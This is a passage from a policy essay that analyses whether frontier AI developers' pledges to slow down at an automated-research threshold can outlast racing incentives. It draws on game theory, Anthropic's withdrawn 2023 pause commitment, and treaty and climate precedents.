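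Companies could instead promise nothing specific and judge each new model as it comes. Sacks said in September that developers are responsible for making AI safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, thinks AI companies can regulate themselves. Karnofsky has moved some way toward this approach because of his doubts about binding commitments.

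But a company that makes no promise will have to decide whether to slow down when it has the most to lose by doing so. Governments, which Amodei compares to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, may also take too long to write a rule once good measurements exist.

A duty to explain would avoid much of the rigidity. Under the UK's corporate governance code, listed companies either follow its provisions or publish their reasons for not doing so. A frontier developer could likewise promise either to slow down when AI reaches the trigger or to publish its evidence that slowing is unnecessary. The company in the example could then have explained that writing code is only part of research, and continued without slowing.

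A duty to explain can't guarantee a slowdown, because a company determined to continue could always find something to publish. But it would give employees and regulators a specific claim to dispute. Governments can also try rules on a small scale first. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) mentions Utah's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under heightened oversight.

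The risk of a badly written rule is therefore a good argument against tying an automatic halt to a single fixed number. It is a weaker argument against triggers that an adjudicator can interpret, and weaker still against a duty to explain.

### If the feedback loop never starts

Giansiracusa also doubts there is much to guard against. Anthropic had reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its systems, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. Giansiracusa thinks these figures show that AI is helpful, not that it is "a great leap". He expects AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

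Giansiracusa is right that the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, since a company can write eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast. This weakens Anthropic's evidence for the loop, but it isn't evidence that the loop won't start. Limits on experiments and computing power are better reasons for doubt. Giansiracusa was also speaking before the summer, when Amodei thinks the loop began to speed up AI progress.

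Even a sceptic who is confident that AI progress won't accelerate has little reason to oppose every pledge, because a pledge triggered only by a measured acceleration would have almost no downside if the acceleration never came.

Riedl's remark points to another worry, that a pledge could be a form of advertising. A company that promises to slow down once its AI can build better AI is also telling investors that it may soon get there. Scientific American notes that Anthropic's June warning came days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Saying vaguely that it is willing to slow down requires little of a company and might even raise its share price. A promise to halt at a stated threshold works less well as advertising, because investors who believed it would have to account for the lost revenue.

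### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, which leading companies can then use to keep out competitors. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

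Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei published his legislative proposals on 30 November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the measures are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, if compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and half for a start-up with $40 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes a similar point about certification and adds that the companies best able to handle it are also lobbying hardest for regulation.

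Amodei replied that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, August 2026). He says Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Legislators can write such rules, as California did by aiming the main duties in SB 53 at large developers. A trigger based on automated research would also spare most start-ups, because few of them could train a model that meets it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, but a small model that answers customer emails is unlikely to automate frontier research.

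The charge is more persuasive when applied to competition among frontier developers. If they all slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei presents this as an advantage, saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The company in fourth place may see it as a rule that stops it from catching up. A pledge that slows only developers that have passed the trigger would have the opposite effect, because the leader would probably pass it first and the others could catch up while it slowed.

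Sacks accepts that a company that restrains only itself does not shut anyone out. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. He objected to what they wanted from the government: a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would override product liability.

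Sacks has interests of his own, since he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. He may still be right about fixed costs, but those costs are a problem for pledges that governments impose on the whole industry, not for voluntary ones.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, wants AI to slow down but does not want Amodei and his peers to set the pace (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a similar position, calling Trump a fool for saying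 that AI needs no regulation but refusing to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and threatens heavy fines. He thinks evaluators invited in by a company are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal. Karpf also says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours do to end up applying for them.

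In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that AI companies would slow themselves down if the law made them liable when their products hacked websites and regulators strictly enforced it. Sacks also prefers liability to an approval process, though he thinks liability already disciplines the companies. The EU will go further from 9 December by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, so people harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was careless.

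Liability works well for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which had an identifiable victim. It is less useful for automated research, because nobody has a reason to sue a company for automating its laboratory until something goes wrong, and by then the damage could be more than the company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more in court over a $10 trillion catastrophe than over a $1 trillion one, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

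Karpf and Amodei are closer on government enforcement than Karpf suggests. Karpf writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, but in November 2025 Amodei told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves (Fortune, 2026). Since Karpf's article, Amodei has suggested giving the government power to block training and releases, and has said that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies.

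Karpf's stronger point is that a company should not design the rules that will govern it. Legislators could address this by writing the rules themselves and consulting Anthropic's competitors and critics. His objection is most serious for pledges that a company writes, judges and enforces itself, as is the case for nearly all existing pledges. It does not rule out a conditional pledge that a government regulator judges, with penalties for breaking it. But as VandeHei and Allen note, no new law had followed in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, so for now there would usually be no pledge unless a company made its own.

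## Whether a pledge can outlast the incentive to race

A company can promise in good faith to slow down and still find, when the trigger arrives, that it would gain more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in other settings such as house sales and flood defences. Their work suggests that signing early does not by itself make a pledge hold, but does give companies a chance to set penalties for a later breach before anyone has much to gain from one.

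### Why sincerity is not enough

Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat, but that a convincing promise can be very hard to make. He describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, if the prisoner could bind himself not to inform on him. The prisoner may promise sincerely, but both men know beforehand that once he is free he will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling also notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue.

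A pledge can fail even when whoever made it acts in good faith, plans ahead and keeps the same goals, as Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and says it will never build flood defences there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. They are right, since by then building defences is the government's best choice. When it makes that choice, it takes the houses as given and ignores that people built them because they expected it to do so. The government would have done better with a rule it could not abandon.

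Investors in AI are in a similar position to the people who built those houses. If they expect a developer to abandon its pledge, they will finance data centres that pay off only if it keeps racing. When the pledge is triggered, the debt on those data centres will make slowing down more expensive than it would have been if everyone had believed the pledge. Governments may face the same pressure. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40% in July, so a government that enforced a slowdown might have to accept a large fall in share prices.

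Goals can also change. In a later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, Schelling discusses people who know they will want something different when the time comes to act. The classic case is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew could know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one who later begged them to untie him. An AI company's board would face the same question if its chief executive argued, when the pledge was triggered, that the danger was smaller than feared. The chief executive might be giving in to temptation or might have learned something important, and a pledge strong enough to prevent the first would also make it harder to act on the second.

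In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster came to doubt that constitutions are mainly a way for people to bind themselves. He cites the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors only want to bind others. Elster finds this too stark but close to the truth, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. A company that asks for a legal limit on how fast the whole industry develops AI would be trying to bind both itself and others, and its request could be sincere.

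### Two companies and a rising prize

An example with invented numbers shows how large the incentives have to be. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each outcome gives a company points, which stand for everything it cares about, including profit and its own safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6 each | A gets 0, B gets 9 |
| A races | A gets 9, B gets 0 | 2 each |

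Both companies prefer slowing together to racing together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. This is a harder problem than an assurance game, in which each company prefers to keep slowing as long as its rival does. Leaders may sign a pledge believing they are in an assurance game, then discover that racing alone benefits their company more than they thought.

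Suppose A has unilaterally pledged to slow down. If B is also slowing, A can raise its payoff from 6 to 9 by breaking the pledge, so A will keep it only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 3. The penalty could be a fine, the loss of staff or public embarrassment. If B is racing, A gains only 2 by racing too, so a penalty of 3 would still keep A from racing and leave it with a payoff of 0. A company might therefore refuse to make a binding unilateral pledge.

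Under a reciprocal pledge, A has no reason to race openly, because B would race too and A would get 2. Secret racing is more tempting. Suppose B detects it with probability p and then races too. A gets 2 if caught and 9 if not, for an average of 9 − 7p. Keeping the pledge yields 6, so the pledge holds if p is at least 3/7, or about 43%.

Now suppose AI reaches the trigger and the payoff for racing alone rises from 9 to 15, because a company with automated researchers can turn a small lead into a large one, while the other payoffs stay the same. Breaking a unilateral pledge now gains A 9 points instead of 3. Cheating on a reciprocal pledge yields 15 − 13p, so the chance of detection has to be at least 9/13, or about 69%, for the pledge to hold.

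| Prize for racing alone | Cost of breach needed for a unilateral pledge | Chance of detection needed for a reciprocal pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (when the companies sign) | 3 | 43% |
| 15 (at the trigger) | 9 | 69% |
| 30 | 24 | 86% |
| 100 | 94 | 96% |

If the companies agree on a penalty of 5 when they sign, it will look larger than necessary, since 3 would be enough. They may then keep the pledge for years without difficulty, but at the trigger the same penalty will be 4 points too low. A company's record of keeping a pledge before the trigger is therefore weak evidence that it will do so afterwards.

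The companies could set the penalty at 9 from the start. A company that intends to keep its word should not mind much, because it expects never to be penalized and gets 6 points instead of 2 if the agreement holds. It might still worry about being wrongly accused of a breach. The companies could also combine a 50% chance of detection with an extra penalty of 5 for a company that is caught. Neither measure would be enough alone, but together they reduce the average result of cheating at the trigger to exactly 6 points, the same as keeping the agreement.

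If only the two companies can enforce the pledge, they may also agree to end it once the prize for racing grows. Before the trigger, they get 12 points between them if both slow down and only 9 if one races alone. Afterwards, a lone racer gets 15. A could then pay B 7 points for permission to race, leaving A with 8 and B with 7, and both would be better off than if they had kept the pledge. The people whose safety the pledge was meant to protect would have no say in the deal.

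### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that B discovers the cheating early enough to hold A to 2 points. If B finds out so late that A still ends up with more than 6 points, even certain detection will not deter A.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies this timing problem for two countries that have agreed to pause. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that restarts in secret needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader when the pause begins, but less than six months two years later. The agreement can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario. The same thing could happen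 to companies that stopped training but kept buying chips, because their pledge would need better monitoring each year to stay as strong.

More companies usually make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the chance that it causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows how capable any team is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here μ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners, n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

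If μ and the enmity e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity would reduce the two-team risk to zero. The model contains no pledges, so these figures show the strength of the temptation to race, not how well a pledge would hold up against it. Extra companies also make retaliation harder to target. If A cheats and B responds by racing, B also hurts company C, which kept its word.

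Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same settings, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability. Inspections could therefore do some harm if they revealed who was ahead as well as who was cheating.

In the two-company example too, the pledge is easier to keep when the companies are unsure who leads. Suppose A is confident of beating B and expects 5 points from an open race instead of 2. Cheating at the trigger then yields 15 − 10p, so the pledge holds only if p, the chance of detection, is at least 90%. Companies that sign while roughly level may find that the pledge fails once one of them has a clear lead.

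The points also count only the harm that a company expects to suffer itself. If the danger reduced the value of racing alone from 15 to below 6, neither company would want to cheat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Better evidence of danger could therefore strengthen a pledge without any new penalty.

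A pledge to slow down can outlast the incentive to race only if the people in charge fear a disaster more than they fear losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Companies might do the same, especially if most of the harm would fall on other people.

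### Who could undo each commitment

A commitment binds its maker only as long as other people are unwilling to release him from it. Schelling imagines a man who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He bets a third party $5,000 that he will not go above $16,000, which gives the seller a reason to accept that price. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. If the buyer had made bets with many people, tracking them all down might cost too much.

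AI companies could make breaking a pledge more expensive in several ways. To compare them, suppose each point in the example is worth $1 billion, so a unilateral pledge needs a $9 billion penalty at the trigger.

A statute can bind all the companies in a country at once, so none of them has to fear being the only one in that country to slow down. Existing fines are far too small in this example. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A power to halt training would matter more than either fine.

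Legislators could repeal the statute, and officials could decline to enforce it. Rules that rest on a president's orders are weaker still. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a January 2025 executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. Kydland and Prescott suggest that economic rules be simple and take effect only after a two-year delay, so that governments can't change them whenever it is convenient. A two-year delay might cover the whole period when a slowdown mattered most, but it would also keep a badly written rule in place for that long. Kydland and Prescott would allow exceptions in emergencies, and a government might well call losing an AI race an emergency.

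A contract penalty is easier to arrange than legislation because two companies can agree to it themselves. But the company owed the money can waive it, and both companies may gain from a waiver once the pledge to slow down is triggered. A waiver would be harder to get if the penalty were owed to many customers, insurers or charities. US courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the harm caused by the breach.

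With a deposit, the company hands over money in advance and loses it if it breaks the pledge, so nobody has to sue a company that might be bankrupt by then. The holder could still return the money early if the intended recipient agreed, so neither the holder nor the recipient should depend on the company for business. A fixed sum also becomes less adequate as the prize grows. Shares would gain value with the prize, but not enough. A third of the company would be worth 3 points when the prize is 9 and 5 points when the prize is 15. At that point the deposit would need to be worth 9 points, which is 60% of the company.

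Giving **a board or trust control** of the decision can take the choice away from the executives who are most tempted to race. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer is authorized to pay only up to a certain amount, and the directors who could raise that limit cannot meet again for months. Anthropic's directors are easier to reach, and they can change the company's policy in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In general, whoever appoints a trust's members or can amend its founding documents can undo it. The members could also change their minds, particularly if they own shares that would rise in value if the company raced.

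Staff can quickly punish a company for breaking its pledge by leaving. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less than they had demanded. Executives who repeatedly tell their researchers that the company will slow down take a similar risk. The researchers can undo this commitment by staying, perhaps for more money or because they are persuaded that the trigger has not really been met. Automated research also weakens the threat, because by the time the pledge is supposed to take effect, the company may need far fewer of the people who might leave.

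Giving up compute reduces what a company could gain by cheating. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. AI companies could similarly hand some of their chips to an outside custodian. If that cut the payoff for racing alone from 15 to 10, a unilateral pledge would need a penalty of only 4, and a reciprocal pledge would need a 50% chance of detection.

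*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that their owner could lock to a set of rules for a fixed period. The owner could not cancel the lock, and others could verify it. Companies would renew their locks well before the old ones expired, so a refusal to renew would give rivals some warning. The arrangement could still fail if someone broke the lock, if the custodian of surrendered chips gave them back, or if the company bought unrestricted chips elsewhere.

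A related paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), asks under which kind of agreement defecting first would least increase a country's chance of winning. This seems a better way to choose between commitments than looking for the largest penalty. A company that expects to dominate the world economy may pay almost any fine, but it cannot train a model without the computing power to do so.

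### When each pledge depends on the other

Reciprocal pledges can be circular, since two companies that each promise to match the other can both keep their word by racing. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this problem by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than the other's action.

A divorce illustrates how a conditional commitment can hold. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one, because the other spouse's lawyer would then fight too. The two AI companies could likewise each adopt a binding rule to slow down if the other has adopted the same rule, and otherwise to race. A company that refused would get 2 points instead of 6. This holds even when the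 prize for racing alone rises to 15, because the rival would know about the refusal before slowing down, so the company would never get to race alone.

The theorem shows that, in any game where two players each have a finite number of choices, suitable voluntary commitments can support any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. In the AI example, a company can guarantee itself 2 points by racing, so slowing together and racing together both qualify. The companies could also toss a coin at the trigger to decide which of them races, giving each an average of 7.5 points. Conditional commitments let the companies cooperate, but that cooperation does not necessarily make anyone else safer.

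The theorem also requires commitments that are binding and visible to the other player. Kalai and colleagues say that their commitments are mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life, and that the effect of commitments others cannot fully observe is a separate question. The players must also settle on the same outcome from many possible ones, though ordinary conversation may be enough for that. The result extends to more than two players if the others can coordinate to punish anyone who deviates.

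Private information need not rule out such a deal. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players who know things that others do not. They can agree to reveal information only to those who have made matching commitments. An AI company could, for example, disclose its capabilities only to rivals that had agreed to slow down.

Software might eventually make some of these commitments practical. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents running AI companies could commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, as long as others did the same. But an agent's owner could escape some commitments by shutting the agent down.

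Schelling suggests that people who do not trust each other divide a large exchange into small ones. If two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross, either may cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks much.

The two companies could divide their slowdown into ten monthly steps. Suppose each company gets 0.6 points in a month when both slow down, 0.2 when both race and 1.5 when it races alone, and that cheating is always discovered by the end of the month. A company that cheats gains 0.9 points once, then loses 0.4 in each remaining month. The losses exceed the gain if three months remain after the cheating, but not if only two remain.

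If both companies know when the slowdown will end, each can expect the other to cheat near the end and may decide to cheat earlier itself. A slowdown that ends when the companies pass a safety test could avoid some of this, because neither would know the end date in advance. But dividing the slowdown into small steps works only if a company cannot win the race by cheating during a single step. As automated research gets faster, the companies will have to check on each other more often.

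## How earlier conditional promises fared

The closest precedent for a pledge to slow automated research is Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company made in September 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. Governments have also made promises that depended on what their rivals did. Those on greenhouse gases, battleships and nuclear tests are useful comparisons because each condition came close enough to being met to test the promise.

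### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. If a model came close to a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training it. The company planned to test for this every three months and after every fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down access to it and senior executives would consider deleting it.

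Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not excuse the same risk from its own. In its statement to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy.

Anthropic loosened its policy in later versions. By May 2025, it had added a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival did not match them. Its governance commitments still included exercises for pausing training, but it had dropped the promise about finances.

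The 2025 version had two thresholds for automated research. The lower one was AI that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to explain in writing how it had brought the risks from models with misaligned goals down to an acceptable level. The higher one was AI that dramatically accelerated progress. At that point, Anthropic would need at least enough security to stop state-backed attackers from stealing the model. It had not yet defined that security standard in detail, but it promised to specify the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.

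### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
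- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. RAND describes its top security standard as "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

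GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. This could make the company's risk assessments misleading. It is a good argument against letting a developer judge whether its own trigger has been met, but less clearly an argument against having a trigger, because an outside judge would not face the same pressure.

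According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The writer may have been Karnofsky, an employee who led the rewrite and used almost the same phrase that day. This flexibility was the main point of disagreement, because critics had valued the earlier policy as one they thought bound Anthropic.

### Had Anthropic reached the threshold?

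Anthropic had not declared that the condition for a pause was met. It said it was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and in May 2025 it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the level it had reached.

But the condition was probably close to being met. Anthropic said some models had clearly approached its thresholds and that it was unsure whether they had passed them. Under the 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

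Eight and a half months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. GovAI notes that version 3.0 defined this threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which was already Anthropic's working definition of the higher threshold in the old policy. If the old promise had still been in force in November, Anthropic would have faced strong pressure to either prove that its security could withstand attacks by states or stop training. It might still have avoided a pause by arguing that the old threshold applied to individual models, since it had not found that any single model met it.

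Anthropic did keep an easier promise under the same policy. When it could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make biological weapons, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof, and it says the cost to the company was reasonable. However, the version of the policy dated 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated the standard, put theft by sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 security. Anthropic still did much of what it had promised. The promise it withdrew would have been far harder to keep, perhaps requiring years of delay.

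### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on and made it harder for anyone to trust such promises in future. He credits the company with admitting this in advance instead of waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model.

Much of his evidence is what employees said. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment from the policy's second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions,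 not promising that they would never change.

Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks that people who break promises should be held to account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, says he never believed in the policy. Sam Bowman of Anthropic admits that the company misjudged how the political environment would look by 2026.

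GovAI is more sympathetic. It sees three options that Anthropic had:

1. Keep the promise and pause if necessary, which would mean falling behind.
2. Keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt the company to claim that it was adding little to the total risk.
3. Drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks.

GovAI prefers the third, although its first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". It worried less than other critics partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It is concerned that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent.

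Anthropic seems to have kept to the letter of its policy, which always allowed the board to approve changes. But in the 2023 version, Anthropic told readers to expect most changes to be incremental, and dropping the promise to pause was not incremental. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of that promise would have good reason to feel let down.

Losing these people's trust does not seem to have cost Anthropic much money. Nine months later it completed the largest stock-market listing on record, raising $81 billion. Investors may even have preferred a company that was less likely to stop. The loss of trust could still matter if Anthropic later asks rivals to rely on its promises.

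This case is good evidence that a developer that controls both the trigger and the text of a promise can withdraw it when the trigger gets close. It isn't evidence of what a developer would do once someone else had declared the trigger met, or of whether Anthropic would have kept a promise that its rivals had matched.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next models from November 2026 to January. The delay was close to what its old policy would have required, but no formal trigger in its current policy required it.

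In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic wanted time mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

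The delay may not have set Anthropic back much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. But another replies that using a public statement like this as cover for racing would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. A third points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be odd to do for show.

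Investors did not seem worried. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's trading has many causes, and the delay was only part of a long essay about legislation. But a rise that large would be surprising if investors had expected the delay to seriously damage the business. Lifland's estimate that it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days also suggests that the damage would be small.

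In April Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to settle that, and January will be a better test. An extension that let a competitor take the lead would be much stronger evidence that the company will slow down without being forced to.

A pledge is mainly useful when a company would not choose the promised delay on its own. Anthropic chose when to delay and picked a length it could accept, so I would not conclude from this case that written promises are useless and good intentions are enough.

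### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both made their commitments more dependent on what other companies do, though neither has withdrawn a promise as openly as Anthropic did.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was below "critical", the highest level. The April 2025 version kept a halt at the critical level but added the clause about rivals that release dangerous systems. As of late July, OpenAI had not said whether the Hugging Face attack meant that the critical threshold had been crossed, so outsiders could not tell whether it shut down the model to keep its promise or just to deal with a security breach.

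Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was less strict from the start. If a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add further protections. The February 2025 version added that adoption might depend on what other organisations did.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a trend of companies weakening their safety commitments as the profits at stake grow. It concludes that none of the three has a robust commitment against releasing AI it judges highly dangerous. The timing fits that explanation, but also Anthropic's explanation that companies wrote the first versions before they understood what they were promising, and the two could both be true.

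### Europe's offer to cut emissions further

In March 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered a 30% cut if other developed countries made comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

The offer was tested at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. The US proposed cutting emissions about 17% below their 2005 level, or only about 4% below their 1990 level. Japan offered 25% below 1990, but only if all the major economies joined a fair and effective agreement. Australia offered 5%, and more if others did more. The EU decided its condition had not been met and stayed at 20%. Several governments had said they would do more if others went first, but they mostly did not.

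The EU itself decided whether its condition had been met, and "comparable" had no agreed meaning. The European Commission had suggested ways to compare countries' efforts, including income per head and emissions per unit of output, but the other countries never accepted a formula. Some member states wanted to go beyond 20% anyway, but in June 2011 Poland alone blocked a statement by environment ministers that pointed towards 25%.

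Cost was only part of the problem. A recession had already reduced emissions, and in 2010 the Commission estimated that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion a year by 2020, only €11 billion more than it had expected the 20% cut to cost when the EU adopted its plans. Emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level by 2019 and more than 30% below it in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy.

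The EU kept its word, because the other countries' offers were weaker. But its own offer did little to change theirs. The extra ten percentage points of cuts came to about 0.55 billion tonnes a year, or roughly 1% of world emissions, which gave the US and China little reason to do more. A leading AI developer could offer its rivals far more by slowing down, since they would no longer risk falling further behind. A developer in fifth place would, like the EU, have little to offer.

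### The escalator clause of 1936

Britain, France and the US signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the conference in January, and Italy did not sign at the time, so the treaty allowed for the possibility that countries outside it would build something bigger:

- **Guns:** if any country that had signed the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches.
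- **Tonnage:** if a country outside the treaty built a ship over the limit, each signatory could exceed the limit as far as it thought its own security required. It first had to notify the others and consult them.

Japan refused to accept the gun limit, so the limit rose. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns to avoid delaying its new battleships, and had to keep them. The US had designed its ships to take either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, and switched to the larger size. A developer that expects its rivals to back out of a pledge could copy the American approach, for example by keeping a training run ready to restart.

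The tonnage clause was harder to apply. In February 1938 the three countries asked Japan whether it was building ships over the limit, and Japan refused to tell them. They invoked the clause at the end of March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan had started building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937 and kept its size secret.

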